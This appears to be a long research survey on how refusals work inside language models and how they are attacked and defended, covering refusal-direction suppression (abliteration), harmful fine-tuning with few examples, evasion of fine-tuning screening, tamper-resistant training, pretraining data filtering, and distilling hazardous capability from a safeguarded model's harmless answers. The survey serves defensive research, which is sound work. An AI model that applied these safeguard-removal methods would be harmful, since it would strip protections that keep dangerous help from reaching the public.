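Whether a student inherits its teacher's particular boundary is an open question, because these studies mostly compare how often models fail, not which requests they decline. Jahan and Sun did compare verdicts prompt by prompt, and their student replied unsafely to all 33 prompts that the teacher had answered unsafely, plus ten more. But 50 prompts and a weak teacher provide limited evidence. A better test would train copies of one student on refusals from two teachers with different rules, then check whether each copy declines new requests that only its own teacher declines.

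## The refusal direction inside a model

Someone who has a student's weights can look for its refusals in its activations as well as its replies. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this with 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each model, they found a single pattern of activations, the refusal direction, that tracked whether the model would refuse. They could make the model refuse more by strengthening this pattern, or less by suppressing it.

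### The difference between two averages

One can treat a model's activations at a given stage of processing as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and averaged the activations for each set. If *μ* is the harmful average and *ν* the harmless one, the refusal direction is

*r* = *μ* − *ν*.

Suppose a model had only two activations. Three harmful requests produce the points (5, 6), (7, 4) and (6, 5), which average (6, 5). Three harmless requests produce (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2), which average (2, 2). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 3), an arrow of length 5. A request at (*x*, *y*) lies 0.8*x* + 0.6*y* along this arrow, which puts the harmful average at 7.8 and the harmless average at 2.8. A new request at (5, 4) scores 6.4, which is closer to the harmful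 average, so the model will probably refuse it.

Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and tone, so a difference between their averages doesn't show that the direction causes refusals. Arditi and colleagues tested this by changing the activations. In the toy model, adding (4, 3) to the harmless request at (1, 3) moves it to (5, 6), where one of the harmful requests was. In the real models, adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Suppressing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, with little effect on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

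Scores consistently fell only on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions about misinformation and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse. They also warn that their result may not hold for larger or proprietary models, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

People have since used this finding to remove refusals from open-weight models, a practice known as abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found no uniform trend in how hard they were to alter this way.

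### One direction or several

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal without relying on averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every direction made by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts. In the toy model, a two-dimensional cone might contain (4, 3), the perpendicular arrow (−3, 4) and every arrow between them, all of which would control refusal.

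Perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one direction, a perpendicular one often weakened later in the model's processing. They therefore looked for directions that did not affect each other, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of these directions together weakened refusals further, which suggests that they act through different mechanisms. The search used the same target replies for every direction, so it may have missed other mechanisms.

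Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 groups of requests that models decline, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees.

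Despite these angles, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mostly changed how it refused. Suppressing the safety direction, by contrast, nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. A single direction therefore approximates safety refusals well, but refusals in general less well.

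### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Safety-trained models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so comparing the two sets can't easily separate recognizing harm from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated them by looking at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last word of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

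Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two directions have different effects. They gave models a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless instructions, but it generally left the answer at "No", so a model can evidently refuse a request without representing it as harmful.

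Some jailbreaks weaken a model's refusal signal while another internal signal still marks the request as harmful. Training a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed this harm signal. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a monitor that reads the harm signal directly. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for the separate classifier Llama Guard 3.

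Later tests of internal harm monitors were less encouraging. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), the only internal monitors that beat the model's own refusals were those tied to its decision to refuse. Each of three models answered hundreds of persuasively worded harmful requests that neither Latent Guard nor Llama Guard 3 flagged. *HARC* (2026) reports that some jailbreaks suppress the harm signal itself, and proposes training models so that refusal and recognition of harm rise and fall together.

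### How a model words its refusals

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, November 2026) examined the form of refusals in Gemma 2 9B. It compared requests for dangerous information with requests about the model itself, such as its hidden instructions, both of which the model declines. The directions for the two kinds of request were about 75 degrees apart.

Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for dangerous requests while the model was declining questions about itself. The model still refused but began to talk about harm and illegality. Safety vocabulary rose from 2.55 to 10.37 instances per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same strength produced between 1.13 and 2.16. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect.

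They also switched off the internal features most associated with questions about the model itself. An AI judge classified each reply to such questions as an outright refusal, a deflection (avoiding the question without explicitly declining), or neither.

| Reply to questions about the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

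A detector based on stock phrases showed refusals falling from 100% to 35%, but 90% of the replies still refused or deflected, and there was no clear increase in what the model disclosed. Anyone who suppresses a direction and counts apologies could easily mistake a change of wording for a loss of restraint. The evidence is thin because the study covers one model family and used at most 20 test prompts of each kind. The 10% in the last row therefore represents no more than two replies.

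### What a teacher's refusals could add

These studies needed only the activations of the model under study and two lists of requests, with no teacher involved. A teacher's refusals could at most suggest entries for the harmful list, and public datasets already supply those. Arditi and colleagues used several such datasets. Joad and colleagues used four, including WildGuardMix, SORRY-Bench and XSTest, and needed only a few dozen requests per list.

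Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, estimated the refusal direction of a small Llama model repeatedly, using different requests each time. The estimates were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, so ten thousand harvested refusals could add very little to the estimate.

A teacher might be more useful if the student had unusual limits that no public list covered. R1's political limits were of this kind, but other models' refusals predicted them poorly. To separate refusal from recognition of harm, as Zhao and colleagues did, a researcher also has to test the student itself to find which harmless requests it wrongly refuses and which harmful ones it answers.

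### Longer, reasoned refusals as a defense

One defense uses a teacher's refusals to strengthen a student's guardrail. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusals are easy to suppress because their short, formulaic wording concentrates the signal in one place. They had GPT-4o write 4,289 longer refusals that each began with a neutral overview of the topic, then declined, then gave an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three small chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary questions and answers, then attacked both the original and retrained versions by suppressing the refusal direction.

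| Model | Original, before attack | Original, after attack | Retrained, before attack | Retrained, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

The figures are refusal rates on 550 harmful questions. The retraining lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by between 0.6 and 1.3 points. The attack then damaged the retrained models' other abilities more than the originals'. For instance, it lowered the retrained Llama 2's MMLU score by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 points for the original.

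These results probably overstate the protection somewhat. The judge classified replies only as safe or unsafe, so it could count gibberish as a refusal, and about 11% of the retrained Llama's replies were incoherent after the attack. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only one type of attack and did not measure over-refusal. They also compared the retrained models only with the originals, not with a model trained on the same number of short refusals, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the longer wording and how much from additional safety training.

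### Aliases and decoys

Other defenses try to make the refusal direction harder to find. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the internal signals that lead to refusal with weak, random substitutes called aliases, then adjusts later parts of the model to respond to the aliases as they did to the original signals. The model should still refuse, but an attacker who compares average activations should find little to suppress.

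Truong tested two models against one attack, using a refusal score on which higher values mean a stronger tendency to refuse. Llama 3 8B scored about 10 before any attack. After the attack, it scored 7.8 with aliases and 5.7 without them. The aliases lowered its MMLU score by only 0.35 points. Gemma 2 9B started at 7.1 and fell to −16.0 without aliases and −1.3 with them, so the aliases prevented most of the drop. They also reduced Gemma's performance on other tasks much more than Llama's. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 56.2% to 33.6%, and its MMLU score fell by 4.9 points.

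The developer also has to add aliases before first releasing the weights because, as Truong points out, an attacker with an unprotected copy can attack that one instead. The same is true of any defense built into the weights.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) keeps the real refusal signal and adds a stronger, misleading one. In the toy model, suppose the defender makes every harmful request also trigger a decoy of (−30, 40), perpendicular to the refusal direction. The harmful average moves from (6, 5) to (−24, 45), and its difference from the harmless average becomes (−26, 43). The cosine between this difference and the true refusal direction is only about 0.1. An attacker who suppresses the new direction removes mostly the decoy, and the model still refuses.

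On Llama 3 8B, decoys reduced the attack success rate from 85.1% to 1.8%. MMLU fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the share of XSTest's safe questions that the model answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. A further adjustment raised that share to 99.2%. Some rival defenses made the model far less useful. With LAT, a form of adversarial training, it answered only 20.8% of the safe questions.

The protection weakened against an attacker who adapted to the decoys by repeatedly searching for what remained of the refusal signal. That attacker's success rate reached 65%, and the best rival defense in that test still allowed 58%. *Fool's Gold* (2026) therefore assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals, and tries to control what the model produces afterward.

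### INSEP and the broadest comparison

INSEP, the defense that Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that an attacker would calculate. It measures their separation there as

*d* = (*m*<sub>harmful</sub> − *m*<sub>harmless</sub>)² / (*v*<sub>harmful</sub> + *v*<sub>harmless</sub>),

where *m* is a group's average position along the direction and *v* is its variance. In the toy model, the averages are 5 apart. With a variance of 0.5 in each group, the separation is 25. If training narrows the gap to 0.5 without changing the variances, it falls to 0.25.

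Training only to reduce *d* could destroy the model's ability to refuse, so INSEP also trains the model to reproduce its own earlier refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. This part of the training needs no teacher, whereas the longer refusals come from GPT-4o.

Before training, a random harmful request lay further along Llama 3.2 1B's refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. Another direction still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but suppressing it did not make the model comply either. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognizing harm and refusing are distinct.

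Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defenses on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, four that altered the model's weights and one that forced its reply to begin with agreement. Because a broken model also gives few harmful answers, they combined several measures into one score:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU).

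Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1. Coherence is the share of replies that are well formed, and directness is the share that address the question. The results for Qwen2.5 7B show why the extra measures matter.

| | INSEP | Refusal aliases | No defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm under attack | 0.075 | 0.063 | 0.504 |
| Coherent replies | 100% | 53.8% | 99.0% |
| Direct replies | 99.5% | 52.7% | 98.7% |
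| Over-refusal | 6.4% | 33.0% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 78.3% | 66.3% | 78.2% |
| Combined score | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Judged by harm alone, the aliases come out slightly ahead, but the model with aliases answered directly only about half the time.

Across all eight models, INSEP reduced average harm from 0.499 to 0.083. Its combined score averaged 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the next best defense and 0.469 for no defense. Refusal aliases averaged 0.378 on the seven models for which Brugere and colleagues report a score, which is worse than no defense. The test was hard on Truong's method because Brugere and colleagues used its published settings on models it had not been tuned for. When they tuned several of the rival defenses on Qwen2.5 7B, most improved, but none matched INSEP.

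INSEP performed worst on Mistral 7B, with a combined score of 0.629, and it caused more over-refusal on Phi-4 than on the other models. On Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who searched more widely for the refusal direction raised the worst harm score to 0.33, compared with 0.80 without INSEP. A version trained against this wider search lowered the score to 0.13. Brugere and colleagues did not compare INSEP with longer refusals or with decoys, which came out after they had run their tests, so their results don't show whether INSEP is better than either.

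These results apply to attackers who suppress a direction or force the opening of a reply. Brugere and colleagues also tried harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, where INSEP made almost no difference. The harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it.

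## How little fine-tuning it takes to weaken refusals

Harmful fine-tuning, which INSEP barely affected, is among the simplest attacks available to someone with a model's weights. The attacker continues the model's training on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), the classic study, showed that this takes few examples and that an outsider without the weights could do it through a company's fine-tuning service.

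### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues worked with Llama 2 7B Chat, whose weights they had, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could change only by uploading examples to OpenAI. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. In separate runs, they trained the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of ordinary instructions. They sent each model 330 new harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 graded the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that received a 5. The starting rates vary because each dataset had its own system prompt.

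| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% | 87.0% | 0.3% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. Using 100 examples instead of ten raised its rate of harmful responses by only three percentage points, and Llama 2's rate stopped rising at 50 examples.

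Fine-tuning on the ordinary instructions did less damage. In both models, it weakened refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could therefore weaken some of the model's refusals without noticing. Budathoki and colleagues later found a similar weakening in students trained on harmless reference answers.

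Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering, most of them involving fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models. For each model, they selected the most harmful version that kept at least 90% of the original's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. In a smaller test, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, so its larger size did not protect it.

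### Why the first few words matter so much

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. Token probabilities in chat models differed from those in their base models far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. On its own, Llama 2's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words.

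This makes a guardrail fragile, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the model opens its reply by starting to comply with probability *a*, and then completes a harmful answer with probability *b*. If a reply that opens with a refusal never turns harmful, the chance of a harmful reply is *a* × *b*.

1. Before safety training, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.9, so the model gives a harmful reply 72% of the time.
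2. Safety training cuts *a* to 0.01 and leaves *b* alone. The rate falls to 0.9%, and the model looks safe.
3. A little fine-tuning raises *a* to 0.95. The rate jumps to 85.5%, although nothing after the opening has changed.
4. If safety training had also cut *b* to 0.05, the same change to the opening would have produced a rate of only 4.75%.

Fine-tuning also changes the opening of a response fastest. Standard training raises each training token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. A compliant opening with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a push of 0.99, while a later token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1. Qi and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama 2, where the success rate of attacks on the model rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to its weights.

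They suggest a similar explanation for the damage from harmless data. Chat models often begin helpful replies with a pleasantry, while the replies in many datasets go straight to the answer. Correcting that habit requires large changes to how the model opens its replies, which may disturb the refusals too. When they trained Llama 2 to write database queries, its attack success rate reached 13.6% after 10 updates and only 14.9% after more than 600.

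Ordinary safety training does little to shape a response beyond its opening words, because it rarely covers responses that begin with harmful help. People who write example refusals don't start by helping and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that training would penalize.

To test deeper training, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which a reply begins to comply and then switches to a refusal. They also included ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its usefulness. The table compares attack success rates.

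| Attack | Original model | Deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing a harmful opening | 42.1–57.0% | 2.8–4.5% |
| Adding adversarial text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Choosing the worst of many sampled replies | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |

Deeper training largely kept fine-tuning from weakening refusals by accident, and it made the model only slightly less useful. It was much less effective against fine-tuning meant to remove refusals, presumably because an attacker who trains on complete harmful answers raises *b* as well as *a*. Qi and colleagues could only add their examples to a finished model, and including them in safety training from the start might work better.

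### What a large harvest would add

Ten thousand refusals from a teacher would add very little to this kind of attack. The training examples pair requests with answers, and a refusal doesn't provide one. The refusals could suggest which requests to use, but the attack needs very few requests.

Refusals used directly as training examples help the defender. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals into 100 harmful examples in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 23.0% instead of 91.8%.

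The best argument for harvesting refusals is that it might allow a narrower change to the student. Crude fine-tuning weakens refusals on all subjects. Someone might want a student that discusses one forbidden subject but otherwise refuses as before, perhaps for legitimate specialist work or to get past a safety audit. A detailed map of the refusal boundary could show which refusals to remove and which nearby ones to keep.

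Nobody appears to have shown that a map of a teacher's refusals makes it possible to remove a student's refusals selectively. Qi and colleagues altered GPT-3.5 Turbo so that it gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of requests in an ordinary test and 63.3% under a condition they had chosen. The change applied mainly under that condition but wasn't limited to particular subjects, and they made it without mapping refusals. Perplexity's retraining of R1 did target particular subjects, but it relied on a list of topics from human experts.

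A proper test would train copies of one student toward the same narrow goal. One copy would use a teacher's refusals as a guide, another the student's own, and a third a published list of prohibited topics. Researchers would compare how much each copy's other refusals had changed. As with R1, the student's own refusals would probably be the best guide.

A narrower change might also do less harm to a student's abilities, but there is little room for improvement, because Hossain and colleagues' attacks, which used no map, kept most of each model's general ability.

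### Screening by fine-tuning services

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the examples customers upload. OpenAI did so in 2023, but its screening flagged none of Qi and colleagues' 100 harmful examples. Better screening could have caught them, since GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst score. However, ten other examples with no openly harmful content passed every filter the researchers tried, including GPT-4, and still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses to 87.3%.

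*Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that by 2025 OpenAI rejected an entire fine-tuning job if its filters flagged a single example. But An, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* that harmful material was much harder for guardrail models to detect when it was embedded in otherwise harmless examples. They conclude that defenses also need to act during training.

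One such defense, from the 2024 work on the first few tokens, limits how far fine-tuning can move the probabilities of a reply's first five tokens. With this limit, training on harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. The model still learned to summarize and write database queries almost as well as without the limit, but its accuracy on math problems reached 37.4% rather than 41.7%. An equally strong limit on every token also stopped the attack, but math accuracy fell to 2.1%.

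A company can also check a fine-tuned model before the customer can deploy it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that does this by examining the training data and questioning both the original and the fine-tuned model. Changes that appear only under a certain condition are hard for such an audit to catch, because the agent may never trigger that condition.

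OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had not used the platform before, and from January 6, 2027, existing customers won't be able to start new jobs. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The announcement doesn't mention safety, but the change will end access to the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues used in 2023.

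### Tamper-resistant training

None of these controls helps once a developer has released the weights, because the attacker then decides how to train the model and for how long.

The best-known attempt to build in lasting protection beforehand is TAR, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced with the claim that attackers could not remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. TAR and several later defenses rehearse the attack during training. In simplified form, they minimize

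*L*(*θ*) + *λR*(*θ*′),

where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *L* is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The weights *θ*′ are those the model would have after a short simulated attack. *R* is a penalty for what the attack would achieve, and *λ* sets how much that penalty counts.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR and RepNoise, a defense that scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful material. They found that modest changes to the attack, even a different random seed, could overturn the original conclusions. They advised researchers to limit their claims to precisely defined threats.

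Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst-case harm score of Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's general test score. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Roughly 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tried attacking by simply training for longer. They reviewed fifteen defenses and found that each assumes a limited attacker. TAR, for example, simulates an attack with a fixed number of steps, and its formula doesn't constrain what happens after that. Some of the fifteen try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. Others try to make it lose its general abilities if it learns that behavior, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

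Researchers applied six defenses to four models and attacked each combination at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Every run made the model more harmful, raising its StrongREJECT score by an average of 0.372. At the highest speed, the six protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. However, a defense called VAA kept one model's harm score low throughout, and in several runs the model became harmful only as its abilities declined.

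These defenses can still help against weaker attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the length of the attack and the share of harmful data, a tuned version of the Booster defense cut Qwen3 8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor their tuned version of TAR brought any model's score below 0.82.

Some of the defenses also fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that two such attacks raised success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, and concludes that current defenses "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". As of 2026, tamper-resistant training can therefore delay an attacker, sometimes considerably, but developers shouldn't rely on it to keep a dangerous model safe after release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight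 developers thoroughly test what their models can do once someone removes the safeguards.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Filtering training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material, while the other defenses are meant to stop it from using what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about hazardous biology. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a classifier then selected which of them to remove. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

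The researchers tested the models with questions about relatively harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On the harder version of the test, which didn't list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier defenses had withstood. Restoring missing knowledge requires teaching the model a subject, whereas undoing a refusal may require changing only the first few words of a reply.

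A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the test supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model to read it for them.

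Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered out generally harmful text, and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost anywhere, while precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents. So filtering can't replace refusals when a request needs no special knowledge, such as a request to write a threatening letter.

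It is also debatable whether 10,000 steps is a lot. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the computation cost about $200, and notes that nobody has rigorously studied how tamper resistance changes with model size. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, since their biology dataset came from a project that cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

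Of the three defenses, filtering has the best reputation in 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it one of the most durable now available, but warns that researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites the cost of filtering huge datasets, filtering errors and possible damage to data quality. Filtering also removes material that legitimate researchers need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users.

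The newest work, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), alternates ordinary pretraining on filtered data with steps that train the model to be worse at predicting medical text, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data as one trained only on filtered data did. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a model large enough to be dangerous.

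If a developer has filtered a student's training data well, removing the student's refusals yields a model that answers but lacks the knowledge to help. A map of a teacher's refusals can't supply that knowledge, so the attacker would need another source, which could be a teacher's answers.

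## Learning from the answers a safeguarded model does give

A teacher that refuses every dangerous question still answers harmless ones about the same science. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such answers can make another model better at dangerous chemistry tasks. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, trained four open-weight models on harmless answers from a safeguarded commercial model. The most improved student closed about 39% of the gap between its original performance on hazardous tasks and that of an unrestricted commercial model.

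### Students with no refusals left

In their slides on the study, Kaunismaa and colleagues distinguish a model's willingness to answer from its capability. Open-weight models are easy to make compliant but may not be capable enough to be useful, while leading commercial models are more capable but usually refuse. In the chess example, the teacher refuses to discuss openings, but its answers about developing pieces and controlling the center might still improve the opening play of a compliant but unskilled student.

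The researchers started with versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that other people had already altered to stop them refusing, before the models saw any of the teacher's answers. The starting scores therefore show what a compliant student could do without the teacher's help. The teacher played no part in removing the guardrails, and the researchers did not use its refusals in training.

The students' improvement seems to have depended on the quality of the teacher's answers. An altered model can still hedge, so training on thousands of direct answers may simply have made the students more forthcoming. To isolate the effect of the training procedure, the researchers also trained each student on questions and answers it had written itself. That should have reduced hedging too, but the students improved only slightly or got worse. Training on chemistry textbooks did little better, although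 they supplied 14 million tokens of text, compared with 9.7 million from the teacher.

### The performance gap recovered

The study's main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*),

where *W* is the weak student's score before training, *F* is its score after fine-tuning, and *S* is the score of the strong, unrestricted model. Suppose a student scores 2.0 before training and 2.8 afterwards, and the strong model scores 4.0. The student has gained 0.8 of a possible 2.0, so it has recovered 40% of the gap. A student that gets worse has a negative PGR, and one that overtakes the strong model has a PGR above 100%.

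In the main experiment, the teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards in place, and the strong model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet after a jailbreak. Averaged over eight hazardous tasks, the PGR ranged from 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest student, to 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures describe how far each student's written answers moved toward those of the strong model, not the share of tasks it could complete or the share of its instructions that would work.

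### How the researchers judged the answers

Earlier work graded answers with a rubric that counted technical keywords. An answer can contain all the right terms and still put the steps in an impossible order, so Kaunismaa and colleagues developed another method. An AI judge compares each part of an answer with the same part of several reference answers and gives a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the two are equally good.

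They checked both methods against human experts, who compared 120 pairs of answers from four of the tasks. They also planted realistic mistakes in good answers to see whether the scores fell.

| Check | Keyword rubric | Comparison with references |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with experts on the better answer | 75% | 88% |
| Caught planted mistakes | 10.5% | 50.9% |

Choosing the longer answer agreed with the experts 72% of the time, so the rubric was barely better than measuring length. The rubric also did badly on published procedures that specialists had checked, which contained about 40% of its keywords, while Claude's answers to the same questions contained 82%. The newer method scored the published procedures higher, at 4.6 on average compared with 2.6 for Claude's answers.

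Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap when graded by the rubric but only 38.8% by the other method, and the lower figure is more credible. The researchers also kept answers to similar lengths, since longer ones tend to score higher by either method. But even the better judge missed about half the planted mistakes, and in this field a single mistake can ruin a procedure. A student's score could therefore rise a lot while its instructions remained unusable.

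### What made the effect larger or smaller

Llama 3.3 70B improved more when its teacher was stronger, even though the questions covered the same harmless subjects. Its gains grew with each successive release from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it recovered 71.1% of the gap with Claude 4 Opus as the teacher.

The strong model in the formula was still Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that figure would be lower if measured against a stronger model. If the student in the earlier example reaches 3.4 instead of 2.8, it has recovered 70% of the gap to a model that scores 4.0, but only 40% of the gap to a newer one that scores 5.5. The average also includes one task on which the student's PGR was about 180%. Without that task, the average for the other seven would be about 56%, still well above 38.8%.

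More data helped too, but unevenly. On some tasks the gains stopped after 500 examples, and on others they continued up to 10,000.

The subject of the answers mattered as well. Answers from the branch of chemistry closest to the hazardous tasks gave a PGR of 33.7%, and a slightly more distant set gave 28.6%. Two branches further away gave 11.2% and 7.4%, while biology gave 16.9%. The exact order is uncertain because the standard errors are three to five points, but the drop from the closest subjects to the rest is clear. The answers were similar in length and format across subjects, so the student must have learned more than the teacher's style.

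Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B on openly harmful answers, leaving out any that mentioned the substances in the test. The PGR was 50.9%, compared with 33.7% for harmless answers from the closest subject. Safeguards that limit a collector to harmless answers therefore reduced the improvement by about a third.

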